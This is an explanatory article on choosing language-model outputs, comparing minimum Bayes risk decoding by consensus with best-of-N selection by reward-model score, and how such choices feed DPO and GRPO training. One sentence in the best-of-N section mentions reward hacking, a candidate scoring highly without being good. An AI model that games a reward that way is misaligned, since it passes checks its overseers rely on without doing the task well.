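# Choosing language-model outputs by agreement or by quality score, and what each teaches in preference learning

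## Why must a language model's outputs be chosen, and what can do the choosing?

A large language model can write many different answers to the same prompt, and most serious uses involve picking among them. Developers pick when a user should see only one answer, and when they build training data, because the answers they keep become examples for the next version of the model. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding generates a set of answers and outputs the one that agrees best with the rest. Best-of-N generates the same kind of set but scores each answer on its own, usually with a second model that predicts which answers people will like, and outputs the top scorer, which is often not the answer MBR would pick.

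### A distribution over outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the step until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole output y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the steps:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ|x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

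A language model defines a probability distribution over every possible text, and there are far too many to list. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that a vocabulary of 32,000 already allows more translations of 20 words or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Sampling means drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature (T) controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. It raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, these are unchanged at T = 1, become roughly 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and become roughly 67% and 33% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, which gives greedy decoding. Top-p sampling discards the least probable tokens before the draw. Lambert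 (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that when a scorer will rank the answers, temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 are common and 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt is workable. Each of these N sampled answers is called a candidate.

### Why the most probable output is often a bad one

Choosing a model's most probable output, the mode of its distribution, can give worse results than an approximate search for it. Beam search, for years the standard method in machine translation, approximates the mode by extending a handful of the best partial outputs in parallel. Stahlberg and Byrne found the mode exactly. Each added token can only lower a text's probability, so their search could drop any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. They tested 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, and for 51.8% of them the most probable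 translation was the empty string. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, while beam search scored 30.3. Beam search's translations stayed usable because it missed the mode for 57.7% of the sentences.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode. Suppose a short sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a small fraction of the training examples is replaced by 10 equally common junk outputs. A good translation remains the mode as long as junk makes up less than a third of the data. But if a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, each is so improbable that one junk example in a trillion is more than enough to make a junk output the mode, although anyone who sampled from the model would almost never see it.

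Their measurements fit the argument. The mode of LLaMA-7B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of it that were trained to do so. These are small models from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The difference between kinds of prompt is more likely to hold. The prompts with a non-empty mode under LLaMA were mostly factual questions with a single answer, while those with an empty mode under Alpaca and Guanaco were generally open-ended.

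Other work shows how thinly the probability is spread. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) drew 10,000 translations per sentence and covered only 24.9% of the model's probability. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) looked for the beam search output among 1,000 samples. With little training data and text from an unfamiliar domain, they found it for fewer than one sentence in ten. Empty translations were also rare. Where one appeared among the 1,000 samples, it appeared 1.2 times on average. The mode can therefore be quite unlike what the model usually produces.

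A single sample, however, can contain errors that the most probable output avoids. Yoshida and colleagues illustrate this with the reverse of their junk example, a model of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error. A typical sample has ten errors, even though the most probable story has none. Low temperatures and top-p sampling reduce this kind of noise but do not remove it. Sampling is more attractive when the whole set of samples is considered. *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) cites a finding that 100 samples contain better candidates, by BLEU, than the beam search output. Using those candidates requires a method for picking them out of the set.

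### Scores that can do the finding

An intrinsic score, written r(x, y), rates an output y using only that output and its prompt x. The most common source is a reward model. Lambert describes how one is usually built, by adding a small layer on top of a language model's internal representation of the last token and training that layer to produce one number for a prompt and answer together. Another source is a judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to grade an answer. A judge needs no special training, but it has its own biases. Lambert notes that GPT-4 has a known bias towards long answers and text that resembles its own. In machine translation, quality estimation (QE) serves the same purpose, scoring a translation using the source sentence but no human translation.

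Reference-based metrics need a second text to compare an output with. Researchers built them for evaluation, where a person has already written a good translation or summary and the metric measures how close the system's output is to it.

| Scorer | What it needs besides the output | What the number reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Prompt | Predicted human preference |
| Judge without a reference | Prompt | A grade from a language model |
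| Quality estimation | Source sentence | Predicted human rating of a translation |
| BLEU | Reference | Share of the output's short word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for brevity |
| ROUGE | Reference | Overlap of word sequences, mostly for summaries; the ROUGE-L variants use the longest common subsequence |
| BERTScore | Reference | Similarity of the two texts token by token, using a language model's vectors for each token in context |
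| BLEURT | Reference | A trained model's estimate of how well the output matches the reference in meaning |
| COMET | Source and reference | A trained model's estimate of translation quality |
| Judge with a reference | Prompt and reference answer | A grade from a language model that can check the output against the answer |

The metrics in the lower six rows need a reference, and a new prompt has no human-written one. MBR decoding uses the other samples as pseudo-references instead. The metric becomes a utility u(y, y'), and each candidate's consensus score is its average utility against those samples. The metric's flaws also affect which output is chosen. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) collects examples from translation, where MBR with BLEU favours short sentences and MBR with COMET produces more wrong names and numbers.

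The rule is simpler with an intrinsic score. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) defines best-of-N as drawing N candidates and outputting the one with the highest score r(x, y). This method doesn't change the language model, so it works even on a model available only through a paid interface, and if what people want changes, only the reward model has to be replaced. Its weakness is that a candidate can score highly without being good (reward hacking).

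### How choices become training

Sampling and scoring dozens of candidates for every request takes a lot of compute. A developer can instead do this once, during training, and teach the model to produce the preferred kind of answer in a single attempt. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on the chosen candidates, which Lambert calls rejection sampling, while preference learning also uses the rejected ones.

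Its raw material is the preference pair: a prompt x, a chosen output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻. The label may come from a person, a reward model or a consensus score. To turn such labels into something a model can learn from, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

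Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training a reward model means adjusting r until the observed labels are as probable as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to r leaves every preference unchanged. A reward of 7 on one prompt and 5 on another therefore need not mean that the first answer is better. The labels determine only the margin, which is the difference in score between two outputs for the same prompt.

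The next step is to train the language model, π, to earn high rewards. Left to itself this would push π towards strange texts on which the reward model is unreliable, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty:

maximise: average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. It is called the reference model, but is unrelated to reference answers. The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge, and β controls how heavily that divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the model could collapse onto a few high-reward answers. Some developers drop the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) do so for mathematics in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, arguing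 that a rule that checks the final answer does not become less accurate as the model drifts.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the best possible π multiplies π₀(y|x) by exp( r(x, y) / β ) and rescales. Solving this for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is very hard to compute, but Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss for each pair that involves nothing except the two language models:

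loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

The first logarithm inside σ measures how much more probable the chosen output has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected output. Minimising the loss widens the gap between them. A pair changes the model most when the model has the two outputs in the wrong order, and progressively less as the model comes to favour the right order by a wide margin. The gap can widen without the chosen output becoming more probable. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall, with the rejected one falling further.

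The selector's score determines which output gets which label, but it does not appear in this loss. At the start of training, when π and π₀ are the same, a pair with nearly equal scores has the same weight as a pair with very different scores. Anyone who wants the size of the difference to matter has to select or weight the pairs accordingly.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, keeps the scores. It is a reinforcement-learning method, so the model generates fresh outputs as it trains. For each prompt it samples a group of G outputs, obtains a reward rᵢ for each, and computes an advantage:

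Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − group mean ) / group standard deviation

Training then makes every token of an output more probable if the output's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Older methods estimated the baseline with another model about as large as the one being trained. Using the group mean as the baseline makes that model unnecessary. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question and kept a KL penalty with a coefficient β of 0.04.

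Dividing by the standard deviation can make small differences in reward count as much as large ones. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 give advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72 give the same advantages, although the answers in this second group hardly differ in quality and their ranking may be noise. Liu and colleagues object to the division because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers succeed or nearly all fail. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO also divides by output length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers, and Dr. GRPO removes this division too.

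DPO uses only the order of two outputs, and GRPO uses only each output's standing within its group, whatever the score measures. A consensus score can provide both as readily as a reward model can. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) uses a consensus score as the reward in GRPO, with no reward model or human labels. But agreement with the other samples reflects what the model already tends to produce, while a quality score adds a judgement from outside the sample, including its errors. The question is whether this difference matters when the chosen outputs become training data.

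## How does minimum Bayes risk decoding pick an output?

A consensus score estimates expected utility, a concept from statistical decision theory, which deals with choices whose results depend on something unknown. The chooser assigns a loss to each combination of action and circumstance, weights each loss by the probability of the circumstance, and takes the action with the lowest weighted average. That average is the Bayes risk. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, getting soaked is a loss of 10, and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1. Carrying the umbrella gives a loss of 1 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home gives an average loss of 3, so carrying it is the better choice even though dry weather is more likely.

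In text generation the action is an output y, and the unknown circumstance is the ideal answer y'. MBR decoding takes the probabilities of y' from the model's own distribution. Utility is loss with the sign reversed, which means that minimising risk is the same as maximising expected utility:

y_MBR = the output y that maximises Σ p(y'|x) · u(y, y'), summed over every possible y'

According to *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, minimum Bayes risk decoding suits a model whose outputs we trust on average, but whose single most probable output we don't. It doesn't protect against errors the model makes consistently, because the formula treats outputs with those errors as likely ideal answers.

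### From speech recognition to sampled translations

The rule came into language processing through speech recognition. Evaluators of speech recognisers count wrong words, but picking the most probable transcript minimises the chance of any error at all, whether the sentence has one wrong word or ten. Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney, in *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors*, call this mismatch a well-known inconsistency. Goel and Byrne (2000), in *Minimum Bayes-risk automatic speech recognition*, applied the MBR rule to the problem. Goel, Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition*, reported that MBR recognisers had improved on picking the most probable transcript. Those systems either rescored a list of the N best transcripts or searched a word lattice, a graph that stores many alternative transcripts compactly.

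The two rules often agree, however. Schlüter and colleagues note that in experiments the decisions frequently stay the same when word error replaces sentence error. The rules must agree if a single output holds more than half of the probability and the loss is a true distance, such as the number of word edits, because that output then also has the lowest risk. Switching to another output at distance d adds a loss of d more than half the time and saves at most d the rest of the time. With such a loss, MBR can therefore make a difference only when the model spreads its probability so that no output holds more than half.

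Kumar and Byrne used the minimum Bayes risk rule in 2002 to align the words of bilingual texts and in 2004 to choose translations. According to the survey page *Minimum Bayes Risk*, the rule was first used in translation to re-rank n-best lists, the n highest-scoring outputs of an existing system. Early work on neural translation kept this design, using beam search to produce both the candidates and the texts to compare them with, and reported needing very large beams.

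In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz instead used unbiased samples, drawn from the model's distribution without temperature changes or truncation. They drew 30 samples per sentence and used METEOR, a word-matching metric, as the utility. On test sentences between English and Nepali or Sinhala, which have little training data, MBR averaged 26.0 METEOR points, beam search 24.3 and a single sample 21.8. All of MBR's lead over beam search came from translation out of English. Between English and German, where training data is plentiful, beam search led by 37.1 to 34.4. MBR's lead on the low-resource pairs also needs some discounting, because MBR optimised the same metric used to score the results. Beam search reached 25.9 on those pairs when Eikema and Aziz trained the models with label smoothing, a common adjustment that they left out of the MBR runs. The experiment showed little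 more than that 30 raw samples held enough information to compete with an established search method.

### The algorithm

Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, call exact MBR "doubly intractable". The formula requires a search over every possible text, and for each of those texts an average over every possible text. Sampling solves both problems approximately:

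1. Draw N outputs y₁ to y_N from the model.
2. Compute u(yᵢ, yⱼ) for every pair. This gives an N-by-N matrix with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference.
3. Average each row. The result is the candidate's consensus score, c(yᵢ) = (1/N) · Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ).
4. Output the candidate with the highest average.

Step 3 is a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces an average over the whole distribution with an average over random draws from it. The formula contains no probabilities because more probable outputs appear more often among the draws and so count for more.

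Here is a made-up example with four sampled translations of one sentence. The utility is word-level F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

| Candidate | against A | against B | against C | against D | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the train leaves at nine | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| B: the train departs at nine | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
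| C: the train leaves at nine tomorrow | 0.91 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| D: we leave at nine | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

MBR outputs A. Choosing the most frequent text would not have singled out A, because each text occurs only once. In Eikema and Aziz's tests, all 1,000 samples were also different for 41.5% to 46.7% of inputs when translating between English and German, and for more than half of the inputs in every low-resource direction. An empty translation among 1,000 distinct samples is as frequent as any other, but it shares no words with them, so its consensus score is close to zero.

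The diagonal of the table compares each candidate with itself, and Jinnai and colleagues include these entries in their formula. If every text gets the same score against itself, as it does with F1, exact match or cosine similarity, including the diagonal doesn't change the winner but multiplies every margin by (N−1)/N. Without the diagonal, A scores 0.72 and D scores 0.43, a margin of 0.29, compared with 0.22 in the table. This reduction matters at N = 4 but hardly at all at N = 128. Some utilities give different texts different scores against themselves, and then the diagonal can change the winner when N is small. COMET does this because it also judges each translation directly against the source sentence.

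### Separate candidates and pseudo-references

The candidates and the pseudo-references can be different texts. Bertsch and colleagues point out that the two sets have conflicting requirements. Pseudo-references should be a large and representative sample, because they are used to estimate an average over the model's distribution. Candidates should be good, because one of them will be the output, and a bad candidate can only waste computation or be chosen by mistake.

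*Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, by Eikema and Aziz, tests the effect of unrepresentative pseudo-references. They compared estimates from small sets of texts with an accurate estimate from 1,000 unbiased samples. Pseudo-references from beam search or top-p sampling skewed the estimates, but unbiased samples did not. Candidates can come from any of these methods without causing this problem, and the best top-p setting they found for generating candidates was a fairly strict 0.7.

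Many systems instead draw one set of samples at a reduced temperature and use it for both candidates and pseudo-references, which avoids sampling twice. The consensus score then measures agreement with a sharpened version of the model's distribution. Bertsch and colleagues cite work that deliberately lowers the temperature of the pseudo-references for models trained with label smoothing, because label smoothing leaves too much probability on poor outputs for unbiased sampling to work well. Pseudo-references can also come from several models, in which case a candidate needs to agree with outputs from all of them to score well.

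When the candidates and pseudo-references are separate sets, a candidate is compared with an identical text only if the model happens to generate the same text twice, so we don't have to decide whether to count the diagonal, where each candidate is scored against itself.

### Majority voting as a special case

Suppose the utility is exact match, so u(y, y') is 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of y is then its probability, p(y|x). MBR therefore picks the mode, or most probable output, a result that Eikema and Aziz trace to Kumar and Byrne's 2002 paper. Choosing the most probable output is thus a form of MBR that gives a translation one comma away from the ideal the same utility as an empty one.

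Exact match makes more sense when only a final answer counts. In self-consistency, a method for reasoning problems, the model writes out its reasoning several times, software extracts the final answer from each attempt, and the most frequent answer wins. Bertsch and colleagues show that this is MBR with the utility

u(y, y') = 1 if answer(y) = answer(y'), and 0 otherwise

Each row of the utility matrix then contains a 1 for every sample with the same answer as that row's output and a 0 for the rest, so the row's average is that answer's vote share. If five of ten samples give 42, three give 40 and two give 12, the consensus scores for those answers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. All five outputs that end in 42 have the same score regardless of the quality of their reasoning, so the rule selects an answer but not which of the five texts to show.

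Voting on answers avoids the trouble with modes because it adds up the probability of all the ways of reaching an answer. A chain of reasoning may never occur twice in a thousand samples, even if its answer occurs hundreds of times. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues note that the "consensus" results reported for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 can be read as MBR with exact match. Software usually puts the answers into a standard form first, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal. For programming tasks, the comparison can be whether two programs produce the same results when run.

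Reading self-consistency as MBR also explains some findings about it. Its inventors found that it worked better with samples than with beam search outputs, and best with the settings closest to unbiased sampling. Bertsch and colleagues argue that MBR theory predicts this, since unbiased samples give unbiased vote shares. They also note that the original experiments did not include fully unbiased sampling, so the prediction remained partly untested.

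With a graded utility, each pseudo-reference can give a candidate a partial vote. Bertsch and colleagues show that MBR has the same form as range voting, an election method in which every voter scores every candidate and the highest average wins. They also compare the consensus score with kernel density estimation, a statistical method that estimates how crowded a region is by adding up the similarity of nearby data points. On this reading, MBR still searches for a mode, but of a smoothed distribution in which paraphrases add to each other's support. The utility sets the amount of smoothing, from none with exact match to a lot with a metric that scores most fluent answers alike.

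### The centre of the samples

Jinnai and colleagues describe the MBR output as the medoid, the member of a set that is on average most similar to the others. The medoid is the nearest equivalent of an average for texts, which can't be averaged as numbers can. Jinnai and colleagues also prove that the MBR output is the candidate with the smallest Wasserstein distance to the sample distribution.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least total cost of turning one into the other, given a cost for moving probability from one text to another. Here, one distribution puts all its probability on a single candidate y, and the other puts 1/N on each of the N samples. The only way to turn the first into the second is to move 1/N from y to each sample, so the distance is the average cost of moving from y to the samples. Jinnai and colleagues set this cost to −u(y, y'), which makes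 the distance the negative of the consensus score. The candidate with the highest consensus score therefore has the smallest distance.

The proof is short because the result nearly restates the definition. The result holds for any utility, even one that behaves nothing like a similarity measure, so how apt the word "distance" is depends on the utility. COMET, for example, can give a different score when the candidate and the pseudo-reference are swapped.

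In their experiment, they sampled 128 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for each of 1,000 instructions in AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following prompts. An embedding model turned each response into a vector, and the utility was the cosine similarity between two vectors. They reduced the vectors to their main directions of variation (principal components) and measured each response's distance from the centre. The correlation between that distance and the consensus score was −0.57 with two components, −0.75 with five and −0.85 with ten.

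Responses near the centre therefore have high consensus scores, but part of this correlation comes from the design. The utility and the distance use the same vectors, and each added component gives the distance more of the information already in the utility. In German-to-English translation with COMET, the correlations were weaker, at −0.39, −0.57 and −0.67. This is consistent with COMET's direct use of the source sentence, which makes its consensus score partly a measure of quality.

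On AlpacaFarm, a response's distance from the centre had almost no correlation with its log probability (between 0.08 and 0.10 for the same numbers of components). A typical response is therefore not necessarily a probable one, at least as these embeddings measure typicality. Jinnai and colleagues illustrate why with "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it", which are unrelated events in the model's probability distribution but nearly the same text under a utility function. They use the link between consensus and centrality to justify adding the consensus score to a reward. However, a single centre describes the samples poorly when they fall into several clusters.

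### What more samples guarantee

A consensus score from ten samples is noisy, which raises the question of how quickly the noise falls as the number of pseudo-references grows. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove a bound for n pseudo-references. Their "optimal" output is the one with the highest expected utility under the human distribution, meaning the distribution of texts that people would write in reply to the prompt. It is optimal only by the chosen utility. Regret is how far the MBR output falls short of this optimum. With probability at least 1 − δ,

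regret ≤ 3 · √( log(1/δ) / n ) + (36/n) · √( d · log d ) + 2 · W(human, model)

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the human and the model distributions, and d is explained below. The first term shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) and the second shrinks faster, so the error from sampling falls at the rate n^(−1/2). Doubling the number of samples removes about 30% of the first term, and halving it takes four times as many. The third term does not depend on n. If the model writes differently from people, more samples only bring the choice closer to what the model's distribution favours.

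Practical MBR departs from the ideal in two steps, which the proof follows. It uses samples in place of the model's distribution, and the model's distribution in place of the human one. Each substitution can make the best output look worse than it is and the selected output look better than it is. The best output is fixed in advance, so a standard inequality limits its sampling error. The selected output needs a stricter argument, because its selection depends partly on sampling error in its favor. Ichihara and colleagues therefore bound the error for all outputs at once, which produces the second term.

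Their result rests on several assumptions:

- The utility lies between 0 and 1 and equals the inner product of two embedding vectors with d dimensions, where d is at least 4. Ichihara and colleagues give BERTScore's F1 as an example that qualifies, while COMET and MetricX, another trained translation metric, do not.
- The utility changes smoothly, so that replacing a reference with a similar one changes the score by no more than a cost that depends on the two references. This cost also defines W.
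- The candidates include every possible output. In practice they are a few dozen or a few hundred samples, and the best output may not be among them.

The constants are also large. Sentence embeddings commonly have 768 dimensions, and with d = 768 the second term alone stays above 1 until n passes about 2,570. Regret cannot exceed 1 when utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the bound rules nothing out at the sample sizes people use. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the bound to be tight, and true regret may be far lower. The theorem is better evidence about the rate of improvement than about the quality of any particular choice.

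They add a version for imperfect utilities, which has an error term that remains however many samples are drawn. They also derive a bound for picking the mode, which shrinks at the same n^(−1/2) rate but is larger than the MBR bound for large enough n. This is weak support for MBR over the mode, because a smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller error, and the MBR bound limits a loss of utility while the mode bound limits a loss of probability.

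Experimental results are consistent with the direction of the theorem. In *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, translations improved steadily as N rose from 30 to 405, as measured by both BEER, the metric used as the utility, and BLEU, a separate metric. MBR showed no sign of a problem like that of beam search, which gets worse when it searches more thoroughly.

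### The cost of comparing every pair

Best-of-N scores each candidate once. MBR with a single set of N samples needs N² utility values, or about half as many if the order of the two texts doesn't matter. With N = 405, that is 164,025 values for one sentence. If the utility is a large language model that grades one text against the other, 128 samples require more than 16,000 calls, compared with 128 for best-of-N.

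Other utilities need much less computation. An embedding model reads each text once, and comparing two vectors afterwards takes almost no time. Jinnai and colleagues timed the steps for 128 samples on an NVIDIA T4, a modest graphics processor. Generating the samples took 134 seconds, computing the consensus scores took 2 seconds, and computing the reward-model scores took 0.1 seconds. Consensus scoring took 20 times as long as reward-model scoring but still added less than 2% to the total time. The quadratic growth in comparisons is a serious obstacle mainly when each comparison needs its own pass through a large model.

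The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer pseudo-references than candidates. Scoring N candidates against S pseudo-references takes N × S comparisons, so with S fixed, the number grows in proportion to N. Eikema and Aziz compared 1,005 candidates with 100 pseudo-references each, for a total of 100,500 comparisons. This beat their best result with equal numbers of candidates and pseudo-references on all three language pairs, using about 60% as many comparisons. Using only 10 pseudo-references noticeably lowered quality and made the results less stable.

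They also proposed coarse-to-fine MBR, which uses two utilities. A fast one ranks all the candidates, and a slow one then scores only the best T against a larger set of pseudo-references. For example, keeping 50 of 1,000 candidates and comparing each with 100 pseudo-references takes 5,000 slow comparisons instead of 100,000. The fast utility only has to rank the slow utility's top choice among the best T. In their tests, a simple word-pair overlap with 100 pseudo-references predicted the slow utility's ranking fairly well, whereas the slow utility with only 5 pseudo-references was too erratic.

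If the utility u is an inner product of embeddings, a candidate's average inner product with the pseudo-references equals its inner product with their average vector. Averaging the pseudo-references once and making N comparisons therefore gives exactly the same scores as computing the full matrix. Vamvas and Sennrich (2024) use aggregated references to make MBR run in linear time. Cheng and Vlachos (2023) discard candidates once they are unlikely to win. Trabelsi and colleagues (2024) compute some entries of the utility matrix and fill in the rest, which is possible because the matrix often has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns account for most of its entries.

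## When does agreement track quality, and when does it not?

Choosing by consensus score assumes that the outputs most similar to the others are also the good ones. An invented example shows how this can fail. A model answers one prompt five times. Candidates A, B and C are similar and adequate, D is better but takes a different approach, and E is off topic. The utility is symmetric, and each candidate's consensus score excludes its comparison with itself.

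| Candidate | against A | against B | against C | against D | against E | Consensus score | Intrinsic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90 | – | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.80 | – | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.575 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 0.20 | 0.4375 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | – | 0.1875 | 0.10 |

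MBR outputs A and best-of-N outputs D, while both rules rank E last. The utilities don't show that D is better. D's consensus score is low because D is unlike A, B and C, and it would be just as low if D differed from them by being wrong. If the reward model had overrated D, the two rules would still pick A and D, but A would be the better choice.

Now suppose the model produces three more answers that are nearly identical to D. They have a utility of 0.90 with D and with each other, and the same utilities as D against the rest. D now wins on consensus, with 0.636 against 0.593 for A, although no answer's quality has changed. With only two near-copies, A would still have won, 0.600 to 0.592.

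A consensus score therefore depends on the whole sample set. D's intrinsic score stays at 0.80 whatever else the model produces, so a developer can compare it with the score of an answer to the same prompt from another day or another model. A consensus score also doesn't measure quality on an absolute scale. If identical texts have a utility of 1, five copies of E would each score 1.00, higher than anything in the table. A developer who sets a minimum intrinsic score can reject every candidate, but a minimum consensus score would let all five copies of E through.

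The near-copies of D should count if they are further independent samples from the model. They are then evidence that the model gives D-like answers more often than the first five samples suggested. More sampling would settle the order of A and D, because expected utility under the model's distribution is fixed. If the near-copies came from beam search or from someone rewording D, they are not evidence of how often the model gives D-like answers, and the new winner is an artefact. Even with unlimited samples, the order depends on the model and the sampling temperature.

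### Utilities that contain a quality score

Utilities that also use the prompt, such as COMET or a judge, measure quality and agreement together. A simple approximation separates the two:

u(y, y') = q(y) + a(y, y')

Here q(y) depends only on the prompt and the candidate, while a(y, y') depends on how well the candidate matches the pseudo-reference. Averaging leaves q(y) as it was, because it is the same in every comparison:

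c(y) = q(y) + (1/N) · Σⱼ a(y, yⱼ)

The consensus score is now an intrinsic score plus an agreement score. If we add the intrinsic scores from the first table to the five-candidate utilities, A gets 0.625 + 0.60 = 1.225 and D gets 0.4375 + 0.80 = 1.2375, so MBR outputs D. If we halve the utilities before adding them, A gets 0.925 and D gets 0.8375, so MBR outputs A.

The split is not unique, because we can move any amount that depends only on y from one term to the other. One way to make it unique is to define q(y) as the candidate's average utility against a standard set of references, such as answers to unrelated prompts.

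Utilities range from pure agreement to nearly pure quality. Exact match measures only agreement. F1, ROUGE and BLEU add little except an effect of length, and cosine similarity and BERTScore also compare only the two texts. BLEURT was trained on human ratings, so it may score a fluent sentence higher whatever the reference. COMET is closer to measuring quality because it also uses the source sentence. A judge with a reference is closest, because if it can solve the problem itself, it may give an answer nearly the same grade whichever pseudo-reference it is given. MBR with such a judge is close to best-of-N with each candidate's score averaged over several gradings. A win for MBR with COMET or a judge therefore can't be credited to agreement alone.

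Adding more pseudo-references doesn't correct an error in q(y). If a judge overrates long answers, it does so in every comparison, so averaging doesn't reduce the error.

### When good outputs outscore bad ones

Suppose a share g of the samples is good. Let S_gg be the average utility between two good outputs, S_bb the average between two bad ones, and S_gb the average between a good one and a bad one. With many samples, a good output's consensus score averages g · S_gg + (1 − g) · S_gb, and a bad output's averages g · S_gb + (1 − g) · S_bb. Good outputs therefore score higher on average when

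g · (S_gg − S_gb) > (1 − g) · (S_bb − S_gb)

If bad outputs resemble each other no more than they resemble good ones, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and good outputs lead even as a small minority. With S_gg = 0.8, S_gb = 0.3 and S_bb = 0.4, good outputs need to make up only 17% of the samples to lead. Independent errors produce similarities like these. For example, one translation gets a name wrong and another drops a clause, but each shares most of its content with the correct translations. Translation also suits consensus because good translations of a sentence tend to resemble one another.

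Shared errors raise S_bb. If it rises to 0.8 in this example, good outputs win only if they are a majority of the samples. Having several valid kinds of answer lowers S_gg, because a good list and a good paragraph have little wording in common. If S_gg also falls to 0.6, good outputs must make up more than 62.5% of the samples. When correct answers are rare, g is small. If one sample in fifty contains a correct proof, that proof loses unless the failed proofs are barely more similar to one another than to the correct one. Selecting by a reward model's score would pick the correct proof however rare it was, if the model scored it highest.

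### Errors that samples share

Samples from one model are independent draws, so for any single prompt their errors are independent too. But every sample for that prompt has the same probability of error, which depends on the prompt and the model.

If a model is right 60% of the time on every question with two possible answers, a majority vote over 25 samples is right 85% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. If the model is instead right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, a single sample is still right 60% of the time overall, but the accuracy of the majority vote approaches 50%, because the majority is almost always wrong on the harder half.

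A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) covers the general case, in which voters are independent once we fix a factor S that contains everything they have in common. Each voter's accuracy given S is p(S). Unless p(S) can be exactly one half, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half as the number of voters grows. Adding more voters of the same kind cannot remove this remaining error. When one model answers many prompts, the prompt is part of S.

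Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly such errors coincide. They had 28 language models approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, programs and answers to questions, casting 174,384 votes in total. They estimated the correlation ρ between the underlying judgements of each pair of voters. For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. For repeated samples from one model at a temperature of 0.7, ρ had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three such samples barely reduced the loss.

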